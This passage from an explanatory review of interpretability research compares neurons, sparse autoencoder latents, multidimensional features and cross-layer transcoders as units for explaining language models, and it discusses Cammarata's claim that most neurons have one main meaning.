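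The researchers could match the target prediction to a given degree by transferring fewer latents than principal components, and with smaller changes to the activations. This advantage disappeared when they trained the dictionary without a sparsity penalty. But the sparsest dictionaries could not match the prediction as closely, however many latents the researchers transferred, because their reconstructions left out more of the original activations. Sparse directions therefore isolate this behaviour better than principal components do, but the comparison did not include neurons.

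In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used latents as the parts of circuits. Earlier circuits consisted of units such as attention heads and neurons, which Marks and colleagues considered too polysemantic for many practical uses. Their method identifies latents that contribute causally to a behaviour, and they used it to find thousands of circuits automatically.

Marks and colleagues also introduced SHIFT, a way to correct a classifier that relies on the wrong information. A person reviews the latents that the classifier uses and removes the ones irrelevant to the task. Suppose a classifier for medical reports has learned to rely on the hospital's letterhead. Removing the latents for letterheads would force it to rely on the rest of the report. They found that a classifier generalised better after SHIFT was applied.

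SHIFT is some of the better evidence for latents, because people's judgements about what the latents meant led to the expected change in the model's behaviour. In principle, the method could work with any units that people can understand. The claim that neurons make poor parts for circuits is now disputed, because Arora and colleagues reported in 2026 that circuits of neurons can be as sparse as circuits of latents.

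Some units are also easier to understand from their effects than from the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. Tests based only on activating inputs will underrate such latents, and will also underrate neurons if some of them are like this.

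### Agreement between models

If latents reflect something that models generally learn, similar ones should appear in different models. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on two transformers that differed only in their random seed. For each latent in one, they found the latent in the other whose activations were most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons in the same way.

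This compares latents directly with neurons over their whole range of activity. However, each latent had 4,096 possible partners and each neuron only 512, so latents had more chances of a close match. Latents with similar activations may also have different effects. The activations of two latents that respond to a journal's abbreviated name had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on token scores were negatively correlated. Both did strongly promote the full stop that usually comes next, and Bricken and colleagues argue that their effects differed on tokens that were already very unlikely. In a broader check, pairs with similar activations usually helped to predict the same tokens.

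Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared a much wider range of models, including language models, image models and models trained on both text and images. For each item in a collection of captioned photographs, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many each pair of models shared. They did this first with the models' original activations and then with the latents of an SAE trained on each model.

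The overlap was usually higher with latents, especially between image models and text models. The few exceptions were small and mostly involved models of the same kind of data. Bangachev and colleagues take this as evidence that different models encode the same sparse set of attributes, each in its own coordinates.

The baseline was each model's whole activation vector, so the result is evidence for sparse latents over raw activations, but it does not show that individual neurons agree less across models than latents do. Some of the gain may not come from the learned directions, because subtracting each model's average activations and rescaling the rest also increased the overlap for every pair of models. The researchers had also removed latents that were active on more than 10% of items, which may have had a similar effect by discarding what most items have in common.

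## The case that most neurons have one main meaning

The case for sparse autoencoders depends partly on single neurons being hard to read. Nick Cammarata disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that most neurons in modern models have one main meaning and that researchers can study a network directly instead of training a second one to untangle it. Cammarata had co-written "Zoom In" and started the OpenAI project that tried to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, so he was reinterpreting evidence he had helped produce.

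Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay informal and its argument a working hypothesis. The essay has not been peer reviewed, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, one anonymous OpenAI employee thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history, while Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch.

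### The cat-and-car neuron

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 became the standard example of polysemanticity after "Zoom In" described it in 2020. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation that, as far as anyone could tell, cats and cars had no relevant feature in common and the neuron had simply learned to respond to both.

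Cammarata looked at the same images again for one thing they might all show, and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. A cat's pointed face has this shape, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. He told MIT Technology Review that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model.

If the neuron detects V shapes rather than cats and cars, it should respond to other V-shaped things and ignore an animal's face that has the wrong shape. Head Topics reports that it responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* also lists fox faces and V-shaped flames, and says that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a Dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate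 it.

These examples are good evidence that the neuron responds to shape, but weaker evidence that it responds only to shape. The pool table is especially useful because no one would expect it from the labels "cat" or "car". Head Topics reports that Cammarata clarified in a 30 October revision that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. If a cat's face activates the neuron more than an equally sharp V without a cat, a full description of the neuron has to mention cats. A researcher could test this by measuring the neuron's response to many V shapes, with and without cats and cars. The cat legs also need explaining, because they don't obviously form a V.

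Cammarata believes that the case is typical. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's claim that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred "pose" neurons, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. To find such meanings, Cammarata asks himself how he would describe a neuron without using groups of nouns.

"Zoom In" also introduced superposition, using the example of a car detector that connected to many neurons in the next layer, including several that seemed to detect dogs. Olah and Cammarata thought that the network was storing "car" in a combination of these neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses that combination. He also knows of no second published circuit of this kind, but that is weak evidence, because researchers largely stopped studying neurons soon afterwards. The lack of any later use is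 a more serious problem, and the same test applies to other examples. The three neurons whose sum picks out "social security" are a case of superposition in this sense only if something later in the model uses their sum.

### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata's main alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata and his co-authors had suggested the idea in their 2021 paper on CLIP's neurons, before he had watched neurons develop during training.

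Superposition and recursive generalization predict different mixtures of meanings in a neuron. Under superposition, a network gains most by combining features that rarely occur together, whatever they mean, so knowing one of a neuron's meanings helps little in guessing the others. Under recursive generalization, each new meaning is close to something the neuron already detected. To compare the two, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find. He saw them add meanings close to their existing ones rather than arbitrary ones. But he decided himself what counted as close, and a test in which raters had to tell real neuron histories from invented ones would be more convincing.

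Neurons could grow the way Cammarata describes and still end up with more than one meaning. Each step from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself" is short, but "iy" and "do it yourself" are related only through "diy". After a few more steps, a neuron could respond to things connected only by its history. Cammarata accepts that some neurons have two or three grouped meanings, but argues that the grouping probably caused the network no difficulty because the network treats the meanings as similar. A person who wants to predict when the neuron will be active still has to learn all of them.

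Other apparent mixtures of meaning disappear on closer inspection. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some web addresses in base64 and to some Bengali text. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali showed the same pattern. Another neuron responded to the *Titanic* and seemed to have several unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The automated tool missed this because it used only the text before each token.

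These cases have changed how Cammarata thinks of neurons. He used to think of them as nouns and now thinks of them more as gates that let some information through and keep the rest out, he writes in a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. On this view, two inputs can belong together because the network does the same thing with both, even if people would not group them.

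### Retraining InceptionV1

The original InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata made ordinary architectural changes of the kind that help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. This suggests that a shortage of neurons was not the cause, since the remedy for that should be to add more.

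He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions responded to broader concepts, not arbitrary mixtures. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds.

This is Cammarata's strongest evidence against superposition as an explanation for InceptionV1, because he changed the suspected cause and the neurons changed with it. It may not carry over to language models. The last layer of InceptionV1 has 1,024 channels, and the network sorts images into about 1,000 classes, so at its original size there is little pressure for concepts to share neurons. A language model has to handle far more distinct things per neuron. Changes that help training also don't always make neurons clearer. In *Network Dissection*, batch normalisation lowered the number of concept detectors.

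Some evidence from InceptionV1 also counts against this view. Using sparse autoencoders, Gorton found curve detectors in the model's early layers that respond to orientations no known neuron covers. Cammarata's argument about poor learning concerns the late layers, so it does not explain these detectors.

### Why the two poles need separate descriptions

For language models, Cammarata counts "poles" instead of neurons. A pole is one side of a neuron's activity, either positive or negative. The distinction matters in gated MLPs, where a neuron's activation is

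*h* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*.

Here *g* and *u* are two weighted sums of the layer's input, and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that stays close to zero for negative inputs. If *g* is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when *u* is 2 and about −5.7 when *u* is −2. If *g* is −3, the gate is almost closed, and the activation is about −0.3 when *u* is 2.

The neuron then adds *h* times a fixed direction *w* to the residual stream, so strong positive and strong negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. A researcher who lists both kinds of example together is looking for a common meaning in inputs on which the neuron has opposite effects.

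Interpreting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately is therefore reasonable, but the percentages then describe poles rather than neurons. A neuron with one clear positive meaning and an unrelated negative one counts as two single-meaning poles. If 90% of poles have one main meaning and the two poles of a neuron are independent, 81% of neurons will have one main meaning at each pole, and many of those neurons will have two different meanings.

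### What the audits counted

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. In sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but he describes these samples as relatively small.

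The categories favour his view because none of them is meant for a pole with two unrelated jobs that a researcher fully understands. The researcher would have to classify such a pole as having one main job, having two related jobs, or not yet being understood.

Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata used modern AI tools to study a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% had just one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, and there is more uncertainty about what counts as one main meaning.

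| Audit | Model | What it counted | Criterion | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | all 307,200 neurons | a short explanation predicts the activations with a correlation above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | one main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | neuron poles | one main job | about 90% |

The two audits of GPT-2 XL covered the same neurons but measured different things, so the difference between 1.7% and 70% should not be read as progress. A neuron can fail the 2023 test and still have one meaning. Suppose a neuron is active only on the second word of "Hong Kong", and the phrase occurs five times in 100 words. A simulator given only the information that the neuron responds to "Hong Kong" predicts equal activity on both words. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is 0.69, so the neuron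 fails even though the explanation identifies the right phrase.

The 2023 test was therefore too strict for counting neurons with one meaning. Cammarata's count may be too high, because a neuron's main meaning can leave much of its activity unexplained. A fair measure of progress would apply the new tools to the old test, or the new criterion to the old explanations. thezvi makes the same complaint about comparing 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B, where the models also differ.

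### Modes, descriptions and predictions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire with Cammarata as one of its five authors, provides more systematic evidence. The evidence comes from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Goodfire self-published the paper in November, so it too has not been peer reviewed.

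Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron on a given text and which later neurons use its output. They then group the texts in which these connections are similar, rather than starting from whether the texts that activate the neuron look alike. Each group is a "mode". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the vast majority of their causal effect, and the others had a few. One neuron responds mainly to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

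This makes "one main job" more precise by tying it to the neuron's place in the network as well as to a reader's sense of what belongs together. It still requires some judgement, because the number of modes depends on how similar two sets of connections must be to count as the same, and a rare mode can matter a great deal in the few texts where it occurs. The paper concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

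Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each, which they tested in three ways.

1. A judge model used the description to decide whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
2. A simulator used the description to predict strong activations token by token. Putting the predicted values in place of the real ones recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that any such replacement could restore.
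3. A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy contrast. Given the description "Colorado", a judge can tell the neuron's passages from random ones even if the neuron responds only to Denver. The problem is worse when strong activations are rare. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 100, and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages of each kind, the neuron will be strongly active in only about one in six of the passages the judge picks. The simulation is a better test because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron, but it covers only strong activations.

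### Meanings that show in the output

Descriptions based on what activates a neuron can also miss a simple meaning. In 2024, the research lab Transluce published automated descriptions of every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, much like the labels researchers already had for latents. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an article on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, discusses a neuron that responds both to a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's Transluce description does not mention "John", but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce that word.

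Shone and Dunlap sampled many cases of neurons contributing to the output, and in about 1% or fewer, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This supports the view that single contributions are usually simple, but a neuron could still contribute different concepts in different contexts.

The "John" neuron is also an example of the confound that *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* describes, in which one written word stands for several concepts. If the neuron promotes the word "John" regardless of who it refers to, then it has one function, and counting it as polysemantic would be a mistake. This correction helps the case for neurons, but a neuron for a spelling is less informative than a neuron for a person. An auditor who wants to know which John the model is representing will have to look elsewhere. The same may apply to the neuron for Colorado and tornadoes, since "Colorado" and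 "tornado" share an ending.

### How loose is "one meaning"?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

Cammarata partly agrees. He writes that the share of neurons with one meaning depends on the threshold for weak activations, the neuron's depth, and what counts as "one thing", such as whether related idioms in two languages are separate things. He gave a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one. He thinks the number matters less than why things share a neuron.

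That reply is reasonable for the theory, but it means that another team could not confirm or refute the 90% figure as a measurement. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes this as a long-standing weakness of reading neurons directly, with no stated threshold for lists of neurons and results that did not carry over from one study to another. The paper proposes that researchers declare in advance which inputs they test, what unit they measure in, and how fine a distinction the method can make. It takes no side on whether neurons or learned features are better. An audit on these terms could show how quickly the 90% falls as the definition of one job becomes stricter.

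### Weak activations

Most of the audits concentrate on strong activations, where a neuron's meaning looks clearest. Cammarata says that weaker activations usually come from related things. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and the *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Tigges and colleagues give a causal argument for focusing on strong activations. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the experts the model selected and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that neurons have most of their effect when strongly active, which is also when descriptions work best.

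The result looks less general in a larger comparison. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%, compared with 7.8% in the Goodfire paper. The share fell with size in all four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token. But the largest Gemma 3 model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. An explanation of a single token in a larger model therefore has more parts, even if each part is easier to read. The Goodfire test also did not touch one expert that is active on every token, so the model kept more working neurons than the 7.8% suggests.

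Average loss may rise only slightly even when a network gets much worse at something rare, just as removing the waterfall unit from an image classifier barely changed its overall accuracy. Weak activations that matter on one text in 10,000 would hardly affect the 2.9% figure, but they could matter a great deal to someone looking for rare and dangerous behaviour.

### Labels fitted after the fact

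Someone who already has a list of examples can often invent a property that the examples share. Hyperdimensional illustrates Cammarata's approach with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and suggests that the link might be that Italy produces them all. The example also shows a risk of this approach, because there are so many countries, materials, shapes and uses to choose from that some label will fit almost any short list.

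*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several methods for interpreting networks, including sparse autoencoders, have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to emotion because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

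The best reply is to use a label to predict something new. The pool table and the Dobermann test the V-shape label in this way if Cammarata chose them after settling on it. If they were among the images that suggested the label, they are much weaker evidence. The text that Tigges and colleagues had a model write is stronger evidence, because it did not exist when the agents wrote the descriptions. But it can only confirm that the description names something that activates the neuron, not reveal a second, unrelated trigger, because a model writing about Colorado is not prompted to mention anything else.

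Bolukbasi and colleagues had found a similar problem in the language model BERT in 2021. As Shone and Dunlap summarise it, explanations of neurons change with the dataset. Suppose the passages that activate a neuron most strongly are all about acting in a collection of film reviews, but are all dates of birth in an encyclopaedia. A researcher who looked at only one of these collections would find a clear pattern and draw the wrong conclusion. Testing the description on a different kind of text could expose the mistake, but fresh passages from the same collection would not.

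Some neurons do not seem to fit a single description. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into more specific subunits, shows three from one layer of a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters. One responds to code for styling web pages and to conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The third had the highest automated interpretability score, 0.93, even though no one concept obviously covers both kinds of text. A high score therefore does not guarantee a single meaning. Three examples cannot show how common such neurons are. Cammarata would expect broader neurons in a model this small, but "mathematical notation and everyday prose" does not look like a broader version of any one concept.

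### From neurons to combinations

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. He worries that a complete picture will be hard to guarantee, because neurons can mean something together that none of them means alone. In his example, which Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside something that represents socks. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, so nobody can check even the pairs one by one.

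Cammarata expects the problem to become easier as researchers describe more of a network, because each explained neuron narrows the possible explanations for its neighbours, much as each solved word in a crossword narrows the options for the words that cross it. He suggests that understanding the whole network may therefore be easier than finding one vague concept, such as deception, among unexplained neurons. In the most optimistic version of this view, which he calls highly speculative, studying the network's own mechanisms is most of what researchers need to do.

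Nobody has yet shown that understanding accumulates in this way in a large language model. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work. That figure can be compatible with readable labels for 90% of poles, since knowing what each neuron responds to is only a small part of knowing how the model uses them together. Latents can also act in combination, so Nanda's objection is a stronger argument against optimism about interpretability than against using neurons as units of analysis.

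## The case for units other than neurons or single directions

Neurons and SAE latents each carry a single number, belong to one layer, and describe a trained model's activations rather than its weights. Critics of both think at least one of these restrictions is a mistake. A feature might need several dimensions or extend over several layers, and a network's natural parts might be pieces of its weights. Other researchers would rather train models whose parts are easy to interpret than search for interpretable parts afterwards.

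### Weekdays on a circle

A single direction suits a property that varies in strength. The days of the week instead form a cycle, in which Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is, and representing a cycle takes at least two dimensions.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for multi-dimensional features in language models in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). Two one-dimensional features can also span a plane, so they first needed a way to tell these from a single two-dimensional feature. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, in which case they would count as two features. Dog breeds with one direction each would also count as separate features, because only one is active at a time. A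 circle is irreducible because every point on it satisfies *x*² + *y*² = 1, so *x* provides information about *y*, and both are usually nonzero.

Engels and colleagues looked for candidate multidimensional features by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and two others did the same for months and for years of the twentieth century. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. The three GPT-2 groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility. The researchers could not interpret most of the other high-scoring groups and did not know whether this was because such features are rare or because their method missed them.

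They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly. At the token for the day, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that token. When they tried points across the plane in Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

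The plane therefore encodes the day that the model uses in its answer. But the test would have given much the same result if the plane held seven separate directions, one per day, and the points between them meant nothing. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined those points, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer, the output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays.

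Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the representation towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In prompts about when a train leaves, moving the day's representation halfway to the neighbouring day's changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a shift of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Sentences that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than around it.

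These results favour seven discrete states arranged in a circle. They may be weak evidence about other features, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, because weekdays are already discrete and a property such as colour is not. The scores of the weekday tokens also partly caused the steps in the output.

The circle's role in the arithmetic is doubtful too. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around a circle of twelve months. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from a month question into a sum, the model output numbers such as 14 and never a month.

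The intermediate sum has circular representations of its own, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On a circle of period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position, so the position gives the last digit. Feucht and colleagues changed the model's answers by moving the sum's position on these circles, but they had to exaggerate the change tenfold, so other parts of the activation probably matter too. They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of one layer's MLP, in clusters that each handle one period. The study supports two-dimensional features, but the easiest circle to find was not the one the model used to calculate. It also shows that a few neurons can be a good description of how a model computes a feature that is not represented as a single direction.

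### A curve for position in a line

Some quantities, such as the number of characters in a line of text, have many more possible values than the day of the week. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens with no information about their length on the page. It has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the length of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit.

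When researchers averaged a model's activations for each count of characters so far, from 1 to 150, the averages formed a winding curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe still predicted the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the model stores the count along a single direction. The researchers suggest that the curve is a compromise. Placing all 150 values along one direction would require either tiny gaps between neighbours or enormous activations, while giving each value its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct without long vectors.

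To test this account, Gurnee and colleagues used a passage in which the next word, "aluminum", was too long for the line. They replaced the part of the activation in the six-dimensional space with the average for a different count. This was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

The curve also helps explain how the count is compared with the line's width, which has a similar curve. In the residual stream, the directions for the count and the width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One attention head's matrices rotate the two curves so that they line up almost perfectly when the count is slightly below the width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break, which indicates that the end of the line is near. This head's output alone would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Other heads use different offsets, and the combined output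 of all these heads distinguishes all the relevant distances.

The same computation looks more complicated in terms of latents. Ten latents cover the curve for the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and usually two are active at once. Describing the head's rotation means listing how these latents interact with those for the line's width. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra work a "complexity tax". They don't consider the latents wrong, since the ten rebuild the curve well, with slight kinks. Later work also found line-position latents that track single neurons.

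The weakness of the geometric account is that it depends on knowing what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes alone and made little progress, partly because they were testing for the wrong quantities. Examining latents led them to the right ones. Character counts are also easy to measure and vary, so researchers can plot the curve. It is much less clear what they would plot for sarcasm or deception, and Gurnee and colleagues relied on latents for the parts of the task that involve meaning.

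### How a sparse dictionary cuts up a curve

An SAE splits a curve into many latents because of how it measures sparsity. For example, if a feature can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1, four latents that point right, up, left and down can reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active at a time. At 45 degrees, the right and up latents each need a strength of about 0.71, so their L1 penalty, the sum of their strengths, is about 1.41. A fifth latent that points at 45 degrees could reconstruct the same point with a strength of 1 and a penalty of 1. Adding a separate latent for every common position therefore lowers the penalty.

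If only one latent can be active at a time, the worst squared error with *n* latents evenly spaced around the circle is sin²(180°/*n*). That is 0.50 for four latents, 0.15 for eight and 0.04 for sixteen. A larger dictionary can always reduce the error by dividing the circle more finely, so the number of pieces depends on the dictionary's size as well as on the model.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two good outcomes. In one, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole curve, like the four latents above. In the other, each latent covers a short stretch, and together they tile the curve. On artificial data made from known shapes, SAEs recovered compact groups best when about four latents were active per example. With fewer active latents, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with more, many redundant latents were active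 at each point and no longer represented a particular stretch. Bhalla and colleagues report that SAEs tend to mix the two outcomes in this way, which makes the shape hard to see from any single latent.

One remedy is to group latents after training. Engels and colleagues grouped them by the similarity of their directions, but this can separate latents on opposite sides of a circle, which point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped latents by which ones tend to be active together and which tend not to be. This recovered the right groups in the artificial data. It is less reliable when a latent responds to parts of several shapes, which they found to be a problem in practice.

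A more direct remedy is to learn groups from the start. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces each latent's single number with a short list of numbers, *zₖ*, and its single direction with a block of directions, *Dₖ*:

*x̂* = Σ *Dₖzₖ*, summed over the active blocks.

For each input, the method keeps the few blocks whose lists of numbers have the largest norms and sets the others to zero. A point on the circle uses one block whatever its angle, so cutting the circle into pieces no longer improves sparsity. An extra penalty discourages blocks from using more dimensions than they need. The paper proves that, under its assumptions about the data, one block can hold a whole multi-dimensional feature and the best solution recovers the right subspace.

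*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) tested three versions of the idea on image models. All three described the activations in fewer bits than dictionaries of single directions did. The blocks typically needed two to four dimensions. One block for faces had separate regions for eyes and noses, a relationship that separate latents would not reveal.

Shorter descriptions are an advantage, but they do not show that the model's later layers use a block as a unit. Blocks are also harder to label than latents. Researchers can rotate the coordinates inside a block without changing its reconstruction, so no single coordinate needs to mean anything, and they have to describe a region or a map instead. Even if a block contains a perfect circle, for weekdays for example, the positions between the points that occur in real text might have no meaning.

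### Units that extend over layers

Because separate SAEs may learn the same feature again in each layer, a crosscoder uses one set of latents for several layers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes the simplest kind, which reads from all the layers and rebuilds all of them. If *aₗ* is the activation vector at layer *l*, it computes

*u* = ReLU(Σ *Eₗaₗ* + *c*), *âₗ* = *Dₗu* + *bₗ*.

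Each latent in a crosscoder has one activation per token but a different direction in every layer, so it can follow a feature whose direction changes between layers. Other versions read from one layer and write to that layer and later ones, matching the order in which the model computes. The line-break study used a crosscoder of this kind with 10 million latents. Shi and colleagues report that, on an 18-layer model, a crosscoder that reads and writes at every layer reached a lower loss than separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents.

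A latent shared between layers does not necessarily represent a feature that spans them. *fmxcoders* found that latents in standard crosscoders write fairly evenly to many layers, but that on average only one or two layers determine whether a latent is active. These latents mostly responded to surface patterns such as digits, while latents that drew on several layers more often corresponded to concepts such as US states and cities. The paper attributes the problem to the design of standard crosscoders and proposes a more constrained one, so its findings count more against current crosscoders than against units that span layers.

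A cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to computation. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If *z*ₖ is the list of latent activations at layer *k*, the predicted MLP output at layer *l* is

*m̂ₗ* = Σ *Dₖ,ₗz*ₖ, summed over layers *k* ≤ *l*,

plus a bias. Each latent needs a separate direction for every layer that it writes to.

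Researchers use these transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model produces a particular output. The nodes are the input tokens, the active latents and the possible outputs, and the edges measure how much each node contributes to another. In the graph for the "aluminum" passage, which used crosscoder latents, nodes for the width of the previous line and the position in the current one lead to a node for the distance from the end of the line. This node combines with one for the planned word to predict a line break.

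Cross-layer connections make such graphs shorter. Suppose that five successive layers strengthen the same feature. With one transcoder per layer, the graph might contain five nodes in a chain, and a researcher would have to work out that they mean the same thing. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that a cross-layer transcoder can represent them as one. The earlier formula for the direct contribution of latent *i* to a later latent *j* at the same token then becomes

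*fᵢ* × Σ (*dᵢ,ₛ* · *eⱼ*),

where *dᵢ,ₛ* is the direction of latent *i* at layer *s*, and the sum covers the layers between the two latents to which *i* writes.

To get exact contributions, researchers run the original model on the text and hold its attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. At each layer, they then add an error node containing whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Barez and colleagues note that this replacement can match the original model's activations on that text exactly. The error nodes would make up the difference for any set of latents, so the match is not evidence that the latents are right. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why a head attends where it does. Gurnee and colleagues needed a separate analysis of the attention heads to find the rotating curves.

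### When a shortcut hides a step

A latent that writes to many layers may represent a feature that persists, but it may also skip a step that the model computes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrates this in a small network whose mechanism was known because its weights were set by hand. The network computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. The first MLP layer computes the XORs, and the second combines them.

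In a test on a two-layer network that evaluates a logical formula, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any latents in the second layer. Only four of the 16 possible inputs make the formula true. The transcoder gave each of these four a latent in the first layer and wrote the final answer from there. Its circuit goes straight from the inputs to the answer, whereas the real network needs its second layer to produce the answer. Ordinary transcoders, trained on the same network with one per layer, kept the network's two steps separate.

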